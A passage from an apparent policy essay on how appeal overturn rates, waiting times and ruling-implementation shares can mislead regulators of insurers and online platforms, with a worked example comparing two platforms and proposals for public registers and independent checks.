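The quickest way to achieve a high overturn rate and a short wait is to approve every appeal without reading it. At the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, an insurer that refused 1,000 requests would receive about 115 appeals. If it reversed all 115 refusals the same day, it would report an overturn rate of 100% and almost no delay, while the other 885 refusals stood. If 200 of the 1,000 refusals had been wrong, at least 85 patients would still be without treatment they were entitled to.

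Such a policy would let an insurer refuse carelessly and give in only to people who object. No evidence shows that an insurer has automated its reversals in this way. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing facility refusals, which is consistent with such a policy but also with a careful review of files with missing paperwork. In documented cases, dispute bodies have ruled for users by default, without a review, but they did so because platforms withheld the evidence.

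Regulators should not set a target for the overturn rate, high or low. Organisations could meet a high target by granting every appeal, and if regulators treated a high rate as a sign of bad first decisions, organisations could lower it by rejecting good appeals. It is safer to publish the rate with the number of refusals and have independent reviewers check samples of reversed, upheld and unappealed decisions. The checks would reveal both organisations that reverse correct refusals and those that leave wrong ones in place.

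*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. If the register showed the same error 400 times with no change to the system, readers would know that the organisation was correcting individual cases without fixing the cause. In Australia, such a register would have shown tribunal members repeatedly rejecting the same averaging formula while Centrelink kept using it.

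### Rulings without results

A platform can ignore a ruling against it, as Meta often does with rulings from User Rights, without worsening its reported overturn rate or time to ruling.

The DSA's share of implemented rulings, which is meant to reveal the problem, can rank platforms in the wrong order. It covers only rulings against the platform, so it probably leaves out cases where the platform concedes early, even though early concessions are good for users. Eder and colleagues report that platforms conceded early in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, with more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

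Suppose 100 users of each of two platforms have good cases:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded before a ruling | 60 | 0 |
| Lost at the dispute body | 40 | 100 |
| Rulings carried out | 10 | 30 |
| Share of rulings implemented | 25% | 30% |
| Users who got a correction | 70 | 30 |

Platform B has the better official figure, but Platform A corrected more than twice as many decisions. Platforms should therefore report both the share of rulings they implemented and, as User Rights does, how many users got what they asked for.

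Someone other than the platform also has to confirm the result. Eder and colleagues note that User Rights has a standard procedure for asking platforms what they did after a ruling, while another dispute body has trouble finding out. If every dispute body used the same procedure and published the answers, regulators could compare them with the platforms' own reports and investigate large differences. Asking the user would be another check, since she will know whether her account works.
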